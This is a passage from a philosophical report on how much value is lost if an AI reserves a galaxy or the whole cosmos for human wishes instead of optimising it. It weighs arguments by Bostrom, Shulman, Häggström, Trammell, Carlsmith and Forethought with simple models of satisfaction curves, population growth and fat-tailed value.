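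This protects the utilitarian half of the estimate from some of the complaints in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique on the EA Forum. For example, Shulman and Bostrom list fast copying among the routes to super-beneficiaries. The critique correctly notes that a large population of digital minds doesn't show that each one, or all of them together, gets more well-being out of a given resource, but this affects *k*. The complaint about the human half is more serious. Shulman and Bostrom infer the 90 percent from the enormous wealth that digital minds would create, without explaining how. The critique suggests that they may be relying on diminishing returns, with people who are already extremely well off gaining little from more wealth, but points out that Bostrom had earlier suggested that future humans might find expensive new ways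 to raise their well-being.

If the 90 percent figure is far too high, Policy C would still be worth just as much to the utilitarian, but people would have more reason to hold out for a larger share. If they insisted on 1 percent of everything, the loss could reach 0.01, which is still small. The loss becomes large only if people want a large fraction of the universe for purposes that do little good. Whether they do depends on how much their wants grow with the resources available.

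Shulman and Bostrom recommend C mainly as something to agree on in advance. Suppose the two sides would otherwise struggle for control, with a probability *p* that humans take everything and 1 − *p* that super-beneficiaries do. If the 90 percent figure is right and policy B is worth nothing to humans, people should prefer C unless *p* is above 0.9. If policy A is worth almost nothing to a utilitarian, she should prefer C unless *p* is below about 0.0001. Both sides would therefore rather share whenever *p* is between about 0.0001 and 0.9, and they would never both rather fight. Shulman and Bostrom also expect such an agreement to include safeguards against minds with a superhuman capacity for suffering, since humanity can thrive without them and almost every moral view wants to avoid them.

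### Keeping Earth and optimising the rest

Baum and Owe propose a similar division. They ask what people should wish for from a genie that can do anything physics allows but cannot reason morally. Their answer, the Earth-Cosmos Binary, is to preserve Earth and its surroundings and optimise the rest. They leave open what to optimise for, how life goes on inside the preserved area, and where its boundary lies. The area might be the Solar System or the whole Milky Way, and in either case they judge the loss from a replacement point of view to be "extremely small".

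If only pleasure counts, as in Bostrom's example, any preserve is at best a tolerable imperfection. But Baum and Owe also consider the possibility that preserving things has some value of its own, which may be especially high on Earth because of its long history of life. That value could outweigh the gains from optimising Earth but not the gains from optimising anywhere else. Preserving Earth and optimising everywhere else would then be the best feasible future, and keeping the preserve would forgo nothing. Baum and Owe do not claim to have shown this. They have some sympathy for optimising everything, including Earth, and say they cannot definitively reject it.

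The preserve also provides insurance. An AI told to maximise happiness might fill the cosmos with worthless smiley faces, but the preserve would still contain something good. This benefits the people inside but barely changes the estimate. On a linear view, a universe of smiley faces with a flourishing Milky Way is worth the same as the idle future, about one 20-billionth as much as the best future. The insurance is valuable mainly on moral views that count the survival of a flourishing humanity as a large share of all possible value.

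Baum and Owe hope that such a division could prevent a war over the future. They suggest that each faction could receive its own share of the cosmos if people still disagreed about what to optimise. This version gives up much more value. If five factions receive equal shares and only one is right about what is valuable, four fifths of the universe may be worth little or nothing, and the loss may be close to 0.8. The loss is one part in 20 billion only if the whole remainder goes to what is best.

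### A tiny fraction of an enormous amount

Häggström accepts that the fraction lost is tiny but denies that this excuses anything. He imagines Bostrom writing the last lines of the AI's program and choosing between two worlds, one all hedonium and the other all hedonium except for the Milky Way. He thinks the other galaxies are irrelevant to the moral evaluation of the choice because they are the same in both worlds. That leaves a choice between 10²⁴ thriving beings in the Milky Way and 10⁴⁵ happier ones, which is why he compares the defence that the fraction is small to a murderer's.

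Häggström's point about relevance is sound for the choice as he describes it. If someone discovered another trillion galaxies already full of hedonium, the fraction lost to the reserve would shrink, but the programmer would still deprive the world of as much pleasure as before. The comparison with murder is weaker. A murder victim exists and has a life to lose, whereas the 10⁴⁵ beings would never exist if the programmer chose the reserve, and the existing people would all die if he did not. Someone who thinks there is no duty to create happy beings will see no murder in choosing the reserve, or will think that refusing it is the murder. The comparison holds under the maximising hedonism that Bostrom assumed for the sake of the example, which is the theory Häggström was holding him to. Häggström himself says he might be seduced by the fractional argument if the decision were his.

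In Grace's reading group, a commenter called diegocaleiro replied to him that it was profoundly uncaring to begrudge people one galaxy after they had filled more than 99.9 percent of the universe with good. The sentiment is appealing, but past good deeds don't normally entitle anyone to do harm. A surgeon who has saved a thousand patients may not kill the next one. diegocaleiro also suggested that the universe may be infinite, in which case one more galaxy would add only a finite amount to an infinite total. Another commenter, LawrenceC, asked whether any finite action would then matter, and diegocaleiro answered that none would if the universe is infinite and morality adds up value across it. Baum and Owe likewise note that even a small chance of infinite value can erase the distinction between their proposal and its rivals. By this reasoning the reserve is harmless, but so are murder and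 the idle future.

The rest of his reply is more persuasive. Nobody has built such an AI, nobody is certain about morality, and people may be more likely to build the AI correctly if they can expect something for themselves. Suppose that insisting on full conversion raised the risk of total failure by one in a billion, because frightened people sabotaged the project or rushed a rival one. The expected loss would be 20 galaxies, compared with the one galaxy lost by keeping the reserve. Häggström's programmer faces no such risk, because both of the outcomes he is choosing between are certain.

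Absolute amounts and fractions always rank two futures the same way, because the fraction is the absolute amount divided by a constant. But they suit different comparisons. The absolute amount is needed to judge how serious a choice is when nothing else depends on it, or to weigh what people gain from the reserve against what others might have had. Dividing by the size of the universe only makes that amount harder to see. The fraction is more useful for comparing the reserve with other things that affect the whole future, such as a change in the odds of success. Forethought's scale is built from gambles with extinction for this kind of comparison. A designer can use it to work out how much risk the reserve is worth, but not whether taking the reserve would be a grave wrong.

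Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, argues against a desperate rush into space, even though entire galaxies recede beyond reach every year. Each year's delay loses only about one part in five billion, and he holds that this relative loss is what matters. With 20 billion galaxies, that is four galaxies a year, so giving up the Milky Way loses about as much as starting three months late. Anyone who considers the reserve monstrous because of the absolute numbers should think the same of a three-month pause to test the AI. Most people would approve of the pause, because it might prevent a much greater loss. The same defence applies to the reserve to the extent that it makes success more likely, but if success would be just as likely without it, Häggström's objection stands.

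### Whether a division would last

Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a world in which humans and digital minds both flourish than to make sure that neither later tramples the other. Digital minds that copy themselves quickly could soon outnumber humans. If they had equal votes, they would control taxes and property. If they had an equal claim to a basic income, the payments could fall below what a human needs to survive. Bostrom's hedonium poses no such threat if it feels pleasure but has no goals. But if a good life requires friendship, achievement or self-government, the best use of the remaining galaxies involves agents who can question whether humans should keep a whole galaxy.

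As one remedy, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and who design later generations to want the same. Limits on copying might also help. To test whether such limits are fair, they ask what people would accept for themselves. If anyone could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, governments would probably ration births or require parents to put up money for each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves at will, the law might make all the copies of a person share one vote.

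Designing minds to consent to an arrangement that favours their designers is more troubling. Many people would object to parents who edited their children's genes to make them obedient. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between that case and designing a digital mind. A programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral default, and a digital mind might respect humans without the guilt or inner conflict that an engineered child could suffer. They think protecting a human minority this way could be a defensible practical compromise, much as societies support disabled people and white rhinos at considerable expense, but they do not claim to have settled the matter.

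A human-serving AI could police the boundary itself, which would remove much of the practical difficulty but not the moral one. If the digital minds came to have a just claim to the Milky Way, keeping them out would be wrong, so the AI would have to let them in.

The estimated loss depends heavily on which side breaks the agreement. If digital minds took the Milky Way and used it well, the result would be catastrophic for humanity, but on a linear view the total value of the future would rise by up to one part in 20 billion. If people broke out of the reserve and took the other galaxies for purposes of little value, nearly all the value of the future would be lost. A 1 percent chance of that reduces the future's expected value by about 1 percent, which is 200 million times the value of the Milky Way.

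## How the abundance of resources changes the answer

Shulman and Bostrom think people could find 0.01 percent of all resources at least 90 percent as desirable as having all of them. That would be absurd in today's economy, because almost everyone would starve on 0.01 percent of world output. It becomes plausible only when people are so rich that losing most of their wealth would make little difference to their lives. How rich they have to be depends on how satisfaction rises with resources.

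### How much is enough

Let *r* be the resources people have, as a multiple of what they need to survive, and let satisfaction *S* be zero at *r* = 1. One possibility is a saturating curve,

*S* = 1 − 1/*r*,

on which satisfaction approaches a ceiling of 1. People reach 90 percent of the ceiling with ten times what they need to survive, and no amount of further wealth can do more than close the remaining tenth.

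Another is a logarithmic curve, on which every doubling of resources adds the same amount of satisfaction. This curve has no ceiling, so full satisfaction has to mean whatever people would get from owning everything there is. If the total is *R*,

*S* = ln *r* / ln *R*.

Reaching 90 percent then takes *R*^0.9, which is a share of *R*^−0.1.

Suppose a small economy produces 20 times what its population needs to survive, which is roughly what the world produces today. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) puts world output in 2017 at about $17,000 per person after adjusting for prices, so at a multiple of 20, survival costs $850 per person a year. For the larger economies, assume the population stays the same and wealth grows in proportion to energy use. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses.

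| Economy | Total resources, as a multiple of survival needs | Share needed for 90%, saturating curve | Share needed for 90%, logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 50% | 74% |
| A thousand times larger | 20,000 | 0.05% | 37% |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1 part in 4 × 10¹³ | 3.5% |
| The Milky Way | 8 × 10²⁵ | 1 part in 8 × 10²⁴ | 0.26% |
| All reachable galaxies | 4 × 10³⁶ | 1 part in 4 × 10³⁵ | 0.02% |

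Shulman and Bostrom don't say which curve they assume, but on the logarithmic one, 0.01 percent of the reachable universe gives people 89 percent of full satisfaction. Their estimate therefore doesn't depend on wants having an upper limit. The result also holds with far fewer reachable stars. Bostrom and his co-authors count only 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, compared with Forethought's 10²², and with those totals the share in the last row rises to between 0.03 and 0.06 percent.

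The curves differ more for the shared future, in which humanity keeps only the Milky Way. On the saturating curve, people's satisfaction matches the maximum to more than twenty decimal places. On the logarithmic curve, it is 71 percent, and reaching 90 percent would take more than four million galaxies. People whose satisfaction follows the logarithmic curve might well reject Bostrom's one-galaxy reserve as too small. But if the AI put everything else to its best use, giving them four million galaxies would lose only about 0.02 percent of the achievable value on a linear view.

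### From competition to surplus

The formula for the one-galaxy reserve extends to any share *s* of resources that goes to satisfying people. With *h* and *q* again measuring how well people use their share and how well the rest is used, a linear view gives

value forgone = *s*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*).

In the small economy, the first term is large. If people take 74 percent of all resources, and other beings could do a thousand times as much good with them, the loss is about 0.74 even when the remainder goes to the best possible use. An AI then has to choose between giving more to humans and doing more good elsewhere. In the galactic economies, *s* is so small that the first term almost vanishes. The loss then depends on *q* again, so abundance makes a tiny loss possible but doesn't make one likely.

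Bostrom and colleagues are optimistic about goals that a limited amount of money can satisfy. They imagine an economy so large that 5 percent of it would provide everyone with $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. This would require world output to grow 50- to 75-fold, or about six doublings. They also imagine a planner who cares mostly about what consumers want and only slightly about animals. In a poor society, this planner permits factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. In a rich enough society, any concern for animals, however slight, leads the planner to discourage it. They conclude that in a very rich world, whether the powerful give anything at all matters more than whether they give 0.1 percent or 10 percent.

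Abundance protects humans from an optimising AI much better than it protects moral value from a human-serving one. An optimising AI with a trace of concern for people could make them all rich with a tiny share of its resources. On a linear view, a human-serving AI that devoted 0.1 percent of the surplus to the greatest good would produce only about 0.1 percent of the value of the best use of 20 billion galaxies, plus whatever good came from the rest. If people gave up a tenth of the surplus instead of a thousandth, that share would do a hundred times as much good.

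### What the surplus could hold

The small economy has a surplus too. On the saturating curve, people could reach 90 percent of the curve's maximum with half of world output, and the other half could keep another 80 billion people alive at bare subsistence. That surplus is large, but tiny compared with the surplus in space.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost while space goes unsettled. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which he took to contain 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer drawing on one star's energy might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lives for about a century, then every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or 10²⁹ a second. Even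 if software can't be conscious, with ten billion biological humans around each star the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

The supercluster has about a billionth of the stars in Forethought's count, so applying the same method to the whole reachable universe gives roughly 10⁴⁷ simulated lives a century. These numbers measure a moral loss only if adding happy lives is good and each life adds as much value as it would if few others existed.

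In his paper on delay, Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. The length of the delay also matters when a human-serving AI might leave space empty. If it waited a million years while people made up their minds, the loss would be about 0.02 percent, based on Ord's figure of one part in five billion lost per year. If people never made up their minds, the result would be the idle future, and the waste would continue until the stars burned out.

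### Would the very rich turn to altruism?

There is an economic argument that people would put the surplus to good use without any pressure. Self-interested wants are satisfied quickly, since a second house adds less than the first and a tenth adds almost nothing. The desire to help others is satisfied slowly, if at all, because the thousandth person rescued matters as much as the first. As people grow richer, they should therefore spend a growing share of each additional dollar on others.

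Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) sets out this argument before criticising it. In a footnote, *Convergence and Compromise* gives it the form

*U* = *f*(*x*) + *y*,

where *x* is spending on oneself, *y* is spending on others, and *f* is a curve that flattens as *x* grows. To see how strong the argument is, let *f* be the logarithm and multiply *y* by a weight *w*. The person spends on themselves until *x* reaches 1/*w*, and then gives away everything else. Take someone with hardly any altruism, whose *w* is one in a billion when both kinds of spending are in multiples of survival needs. They will spend the first $850 billion a year on themselves. But an equal share of the reachable universe would be worth 4 × 10³⁶ times what they need to survive, and they would keep only one part in 4 × 10²⁷ of it.

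Forethought accepts part of this. If people deliberately decide how to use the cosmos, most resources will go to whichever wants are slowest to be satisfied. But those wants need not be altruistic. Some people might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might want more and more shrines to their own image. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which summarizes their essay for Forethought, adds that people might collect galaxies like stamps.

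This reply is more damaging than it first appears, because a weak altruistic preference ends up directing the surplus only if every selfish want eventually flattens. *U* could include a second term that never flattens, such as *vz*, where *z* is spending on a private collection of galaxies. In that case, once the ordinary wants are nearly satisfied, the whole surplus goes to helping others if *w* is larger than *v*, and to the collection if *v* is larger. Someone who cares 1 percent more about the collection than about helping others will give nothing, however rich they become.

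Bostrom had doubts about this in 2003. He noted that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money, which suggests that more wealth soon stops helping. But he added that advanced technology could turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and that it is "by no means clear" that each further gain in these must be worth less than the last. Satisfying a want for longer bliss would at least produce happiness, so *h* need not be tiny, though satisfying a want for shrines might produce almost nothing of value.

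The spending of the very rich provides some evidence, which Forethought reads pessimistically. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn them $800 billion a year at a 5 percent real return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6 percent of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this is barely a greater fraction than the middle class gives, although billionaires are many orders of magnitude richer. *AI alignment shouldn’t be conflated with AI moral achievement*, an essay on the EA Forum, similarly argues that AIs that do what people intend will probably be used to raise the consumption of the humans alive at the time, and that most consumption serves selfish desires.

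The 6 percent figure is rough because it compares estimated giving with an assumed income. Nobody has directly counted billionaires' giving, so *Convergence and Compromise* starts from an estimate that people worth more than $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022 and assigns billionaires a share in proportion to their wealth. Billionaires also reinvest most of what they earn, and their giving may be 20 to 50 percent of what they spend. Total giving may also rise sharply soon. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic donors at perhaps $400 billion. It suggests spending could be $40 billion a year but warns that the range of possible outcomes is very wide.

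Even an accurate figure would not settle much. The barely altruistic person in the example gives nothing until they spend $850 billion a year on themselves, so today's billionaires may still be too poor to have reached that point. They also act on their present wishes, whereas a human-serving AI would follow their extrapolated ones. The reinvestment is more worrying than the low giving. People who have run out of things to buy and still prefer a larger fortune to a larger gift may already have an insatiable desire for wealth or control. Or they may be saving to give later, and we cannot tell these motives apart from the aggregate figures.

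Moorhouse gives another reason for caution in the discussion below the summary. As a society gets richer, it becomes cheaper to help others, but it usually becomes cheaper for them to help themselves too. He notes that animals are an exception. So are the beings who might one day live in distant galaxies, since they can't help themselves until someone creates them.

### If wants grow with wealth

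The curves so far assume a fixed set of goods. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Trammell imagines a society called the Golden Horde, whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would find that welfare rises with the number of horses but levels off. They would be right about horses, but a middle-class person today seems better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else, because new products have raised the level that welfare can reach.

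In Trammell's model people divide their spending equally among *L* kinds of product that can't replace one another. A loaf twice the usual size doesn't count as a new kind, but a smartphone does. For one natural choice of curve, total satisfaction is

*L*(1 − *L*/*C*),

where *C* is total consumption. With *L* set to 1 this is the saturating curve from the table. The ceiling is now *L*, and people need *C* = 10*L* to get 90 percent of the way there. If the range of products grows exactly as fast as the economy, people will need half of everything to reach 90 percent, whether they have one planet or 20 billion galaxies. There is then never much of a surplus, and the conflict of the small economy is permanent.

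But this holds only if wants grow almost exactly as fast as the economy. Suppose the range of products grows by 0.9 percent for each 1 percent of economic growth. By the time humanity has the reachable universe, the share of resources it needs has fallen from 50 percent to about 0.015 percent. If the range grows half as fast as the economy, the share falls to about one part in 10¹⁸.

Trammell suggests a way to estimate the rate from interest rates. In his model people save for a richer future partly because they expect it to contain better things to buy, and the growth of the product range equals

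*g* − (*i* − *δ*)/*η*,

where *g* is the growth of consumption, *i* the interest rate, *δ* people's impatience, and *η* how sharply each curve bends. If *g* and *i* − *δ* are both 2 percent and *η* is 2, for illustration, the range grows by 1 percent a year, half as fast as consumption. Extending such a rate across 35 orders of magnitude is a stretch. Invention may also run out long before the stars do, and then the ceiling stops rising. The main exception would be goods that are themselves enormous, such as a sculpture made of galaxies.

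Trammell mentions two other ways wants could keep up with resources, which are that people get used to what they have and that they compare themselves with their neighbours. Comparison is the harder problem, because if satisfaction depends only on having more than a rival, doubling both fortunes makes neither person more satisfied. Forethought's example is a person who wants more galactic-scale art installations than a cosmic rival has. Two such people could use up any surplus. They could also agree to cut their displays by the same proportion, which would free nearly all of the surplus without changing their ranking.

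### If population catches up

Wealth per person also depends on the size of the population. On the saturating curve, the Sun's output could keep 4 × 10¹³ times the present population at the 90 percent level. The population would reach that size after 45 doublings, which would take a little over 3,000 years at 1 percent growth a year. Digital minds that doubled every month would reach it in less than four years, if they could build hardware that fast and each needed as many resources as a human. If each needed only 1/120 as much, they would reach the limit seven months later.

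Expansion into space can't solve this. The volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light. A population that keeps doubling will eventually outgrow that volume. Shulman and Bostrom therefore describe the claims of a fast-copying population on public funds as "effectively insatiable".

How much value is lost depends on what the new minds' lives are like. If they are flourishing super-beneficiaries, they again compete with humans for resources, but on a linear view this competition loses no value. The outcome is much worse if copying continues until each mind earns just enough to cover the cost of running it. Bostrom and colleagues warn that such minds might work as hard as possible until someone shut them down for no longer being cost-effective, and that the most productive kind of worker may not be happy. In that case, *q* could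 be close to zero or negative even with almost all the resources in use.

They prefer population controls, such as requiring a deposit to cover each new mind's needs, which Shulman and Bostrom also consider, with occasional free permits as long as the population grows no faster than the economy. A human-serving AI could enforce such a rule, and people would have good reason to want this, since they would be among the first to go hungry without it.

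## The case that the loss is large

Suppose the human-serving AI keeps the population in check and makes everyone rich, and people then use all the reachable galaxies for whatever they want. On a linear view, this human-use future is only as good as the average use of a galaxy. Several writers think this average could be close to zero even if everyone is content. They argue that a future can go right in almost every respect and still lose most of its value to one mistake. Yudkowsky made this argument in 2009 about AIs with inhuman goals, and later writers applied it to human beings.

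### One missing ingredient

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail. He imagines three minds that each lack a single ingredient of human values, and he thinks each would produce a future with next to no value. The first has nearly every human value except a dislike of boredom, so it finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time. The second wants all the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether anything real lies behind them, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. The third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

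*Complexity of value*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, compares getting human values almost right to dialling a phone number with one wrong digit. Getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent similar to your friend.

Yudkowsky was answering people who expect intelligent minds to create a wonderful future even if their goals are alien. His argument doesn't count against an AI that carries out humanity's extrapolated wishes, because those wishes presumably include the dislike of boredom and the interest in reality. On its own, the argument favours that AI over one whose designers wrote down a moral theory and left something out. It supports the claim that the loss is large only if people's wishes, even on reflection, omit something that matters morally.

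Katja Grace objects in *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019) that examples like these leave out a value entirely, which she compares to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces makes smaller mistakes, and most of the faces it generates look right. An AI that learned about human flourishing similarly might create what she calls a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one imaginable. Her objection applies to an AI that serves humanity if people, on reflection, care about everything that matters and only weigh it slightly wrong. It fails if they care nothing about, for example, how many happy beings exist, because they have then left out a value entirely.

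### Other people's values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) why the argument should apply only to AIs. Yudkowsky treats endlessly repeated bliss as worthless, but some of Carlsmith's friends endorse it, or see nothing wrong with optimal experiences in a simulated reality. If they still thought so on reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards their ideal future would be almost as bad as a universe full of paperclips, the stock example of a pointless future.

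Carlsmith traces the general worry to an extreme form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once someone tries hard to maximise it. Suppose two value systems agree about familiar cases, such as giving to charity and stealing from the poor. Someone choosing among ordinary options will do about equally well by either system. A superintelligence can search a far larger set of options for the one that scores highest on the first system. It may find something so strange that agreement about charity and theft doesn't predict how the second system ranks it. In the worst case, the result is no better by the second system's standards than matter arranged at random.

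Carlsmith, following the blogger Scott Alexander, compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then separate. Classical and negative utilitarians are alike in most ways, but with unlimited power a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian would empty it. Even two classical utilitarians might favour slightly different kinds of hedonium and regard each other's as worthless.

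How far two systems diverge depends on the size of the errors. Suppose a person ranks options by their true value plus an independent error. If the errors can be far larger than true value ever is, the top-ranked option will almost certainly rank first because of a huge error. If true value varies much more than the errors do, the top-ranked option will probably be valuable. Carlsmith accepts that the argument needs a fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down, and he thinks plenty of people would produce something far better than paperclips if they ruled the universe. He also suspects that much of the danger comes from imagining a single agent who becomes dictator and optimises without restraint.

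The human-serving AI is less dangerous than a dictator because it combines many people's wishes and is not allowed to wrong anyone. But combining wishes doesn't make them morally accurate. Suppose everyone directs an equal share of the galaxies, one person in a hundred wants what is truly valuable, and the others want things of no value. The human-use future is then worth 0.01 on a linear view. It is worth more only if more people want what is truly valuable or if the other things people want have some value too.

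### A utopia with hidden flaws

*No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought paper by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, makes the most detailed case that futures people would love can miss most of the achievable value. It starts from a common-sense utopia with a hundred billion happy people and a restored Earth. People can choose among many cultures and can live beyond Earth. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

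In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, they admit that they would intuitively choose this world over a 10 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction, but they argue that this intuition is mistaken.

One flaw on Forethought's list is small size. If value grows linearly with resources, a utopia around a single star is worth at most about one part in 10²² of the best possible future. The human-use future fills every galaxy, so it doesn't have this flaw, but it does have the others on the list.

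People could be wrong about what makes a life go well. Hedonists count only conscious experience. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and preference theorists think a life goes well when people get what they want. These theories have similar practical implications today, because money, health and education benefit people on any of them. The implications could diverge sharply once a civilisation can design minds. It might build blissful machines that never grow or choose anything, which an objective-list theorist might consider almost worthless. Or it might fill the galaxies with artists and scholars, which a hedonist would regard as a waste of resources that could have produced far more bliss.

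People could also create the wrong number of lives. Suppose a region can support either a trillion lives with a well-being of 1 or a billion lives with a well-being of 100. On the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being, the larger population is worth ten times as much. On a critical-level view, the value of a life is its well-being minus some threshold, so lives below the threshold subtract value. With a threshold of 2, the billion lives are worth 98 billion and the trillion lives are worth minus a trillion. Either choice therefore loses most of the achievable value on one of the two views.

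Forethought also lists less familiar mistakes. People might ban the most valuable goods as unnatural, just as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. They might fill space with nearly identical lives when variety matters, or use up resources quickly when slower use would support more life. They might also fix their values permanently before thinking them through.

The inhabitants might never notice the loss. Few people today feel that their country would be better if it had more citizens, even if the extra citizens would be glad to exist. Future people could also engineer their own or their descendants' preferences so that mediocre lives fully satisfied them. So even if everyone in the human-use future were content, that would be weak evidence that they were using the galaxies well.

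### Why one flaw could cost so much

Forethought explains the damage a single flaw can do by treating value as a product. Suppose the value of the future depends on *N* factors, each with a score between 0 and 1, so that

*V* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ.

Forethought gives six scores as an example: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. They average 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be 0.71, so that one score accounts for most of the loss.

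In the full model, each factor's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, regardless of the others. Each score therefore averages one half, and the product of *N* independent scores averages 2^−*N*. These are the results with five factors.

| Future | Value |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.009 |
| Average | 0.031 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 |

Even a future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034. Forethought takes the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future in this model, and the average future is worth 6.5 percent of that. Forethought's general definition puts the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile, which is worth 0.64, and the average future achieves about 5 percent of that. An optimising AI that succeeded would get every factor nearly right and achieve a value close to 1. Measured against 1, the average future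 achieves 3 percent, and the loss is 0.97.

Some factors necessarily multiply. Total well-being, for example, is the number of lives times their average well-being, so doing badly on either makes the total small. For other factors, multiplication is an assumption. Forethought gives the example of someone whose life goes well in every way except that they have severe depression. Such a life may be closer to an average life than to the best lives, as the model predicts, but it can still contain a great deal of value. If value were the average of the factors instead of their product, the expected value would be 0.5 regardless of the number of factors.

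### Wrongs and shortfalls

Forethought calls failures on this scale moral catastrophes, a term it uses mainly for lost value, whether or not anyone does wrong. The human-serving AI is not allowed to do wrong or help others do it, so it would prevent some of these failures and allow others. In this report, a failure counts as a wrong if a ban on impermissible acts would rule it out, and as a shortfall otherwise.

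| Area | Wrongs | Shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | People abuse conscious minds or delete them against their will | The minds live decently but far less well than they could |
| Population | People create lives of misery | People create too few happy lives |
| Well-being | Rulers force people into pleasure machines | People freely choose the wrong kind of bliss |
| Space | Some people seize galaxies that belong to others | Galaxies go to owners who do little good with them |
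| Variety | Rulers impose one way of life on everyone | People choose to fill space with nearly identical lives |

If people own digital minds that enjoy their work, the ownership may be wrong in itself, in which case moral limits would rule it out, or it may merely produce less well-being than freedom would, in which case they might allow it. Moral limits could also cause a loss. If justice requires giving digital minds full political rights, the AI's refusal to do wrong could lead to a society run by a digital majority, which would lose almost everything worthwhile on views that give human values special importance.

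Forethought points out that since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishments, often without recognising them as wrong. Tens of billions of animals live in misery on farms each year. Opponents of abortion, who count over 70 million a year, and socialists, who object to extreme inequality, see other catastrophes today.

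Societies can overlook enormous moral failures, such as slavery and factory farming. But these are wrongs, so the human-serving AI would not repeat them. Clear historical examples of value lost without wrongdoing are rarer, perhaps because people who would have been happy but were never born cannot object. History is therefore much better evidence that unconstrained human rule would go badly than that the human-serving AI would.

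Forethought doesn't apply its model to an AI with moral constraints, but the model can illustrate that case. Suppose two of the five factors concern wrongs, such as the abuse of digital minds and the creation of misery, and the constraints raise both scores to 1. The other three concern shortfalls and stay random. The average value then rises from 2^−5 to 2^−3, or 0.125. This is four times the unconstrained average, but it still forgoes 0.875 of the possible value.

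The average now depends only on the number of shortfalls, not on how many wrongs the AI prevents. It is 0.5 with one shortfall and about 0.001 with ten. A score of 1 is also generous, since digital minds can escape abuse and still have much worse lives than they could have had. If the constraints only guarantee that the two scores fall between 0.5 and 1, the average drops to 0.07.

### How good an average use would be

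A linear view permits a more direct estimate of the human-use future. Let *s*ᵢ be the share of resources that people devote to use *i*, and let *e*ᵢ be the value that use produces per unit of resources, as a fraction of what the best use produces. Then

*v* = Σ *s*ᵢ*e*ᵢ,

which is the average quality of use. If people put a tenth of their resources to the best use and the rest to uses a thousandth as good, the future is worth 0.1009. The other nine tenths of the universe contribute less than 0.001.

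The estimated loss depends on how far typical uses of resources fall below the best. Forethought argues that the distribution of value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses are far better than the rest. Some arrangement of matter should produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best future would copy it as often as possible. It might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. People who filled space with anything much less efficient would miss most of the value.

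Forethought thinks the quality of experience follows a fat-tailed distribution, as wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers do. Dostoevsky described moments before his epileptic seizures so joyful that one might give up ten years of life for a few seconds of them, which, taken literally, makes each second worth about three years. Forethought suspects that he was exaggerating. It also cites a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. A ratio of two between remembered experiences is consistent with a fat tail but is far smaller than the thousandfold differences that would make typical uses nearly worthless.

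Forethought's better argument is that anyone unsure about the shape of the distribution should act almost as if it were fat-tailed. Suppose a typical use produces 1 unit of value and the best use is equally likely to produce 1.25 units or 1,000. Because choices between gambles define the scale of value, someone with a linear view should average the amounts. The best use then produces about 500 units on average, and the typical use is worth about 0.002 of that. Averaging the typical use's two possible shares of the best, 0.8 and 0.001, would instead give 0.4. The argument holds only if the chance of an enormous gap is not tiny.

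Forethought also thinks that the vast majority of possible uses have essentially no value. That is surely true of random arrangements of matter, but people would fill their galaxies with things they love, and many of these, such as friendship and music, appear on most lists of what is valuable. The relevant average covers only the uses people would choose, and it could be much higher.

Fat tails also make Carlsmith's worry about Goodhart's law less serious. A flawed guide leads to worthless results when its errors are larger than the differences in value it should track. If some uses are thousands of times better than others, even people with badly flawed values might recognise a few of the best ones. But they would have to devote a large share of their resources to those uses, since a slight preference for them would make little difference to *v*.

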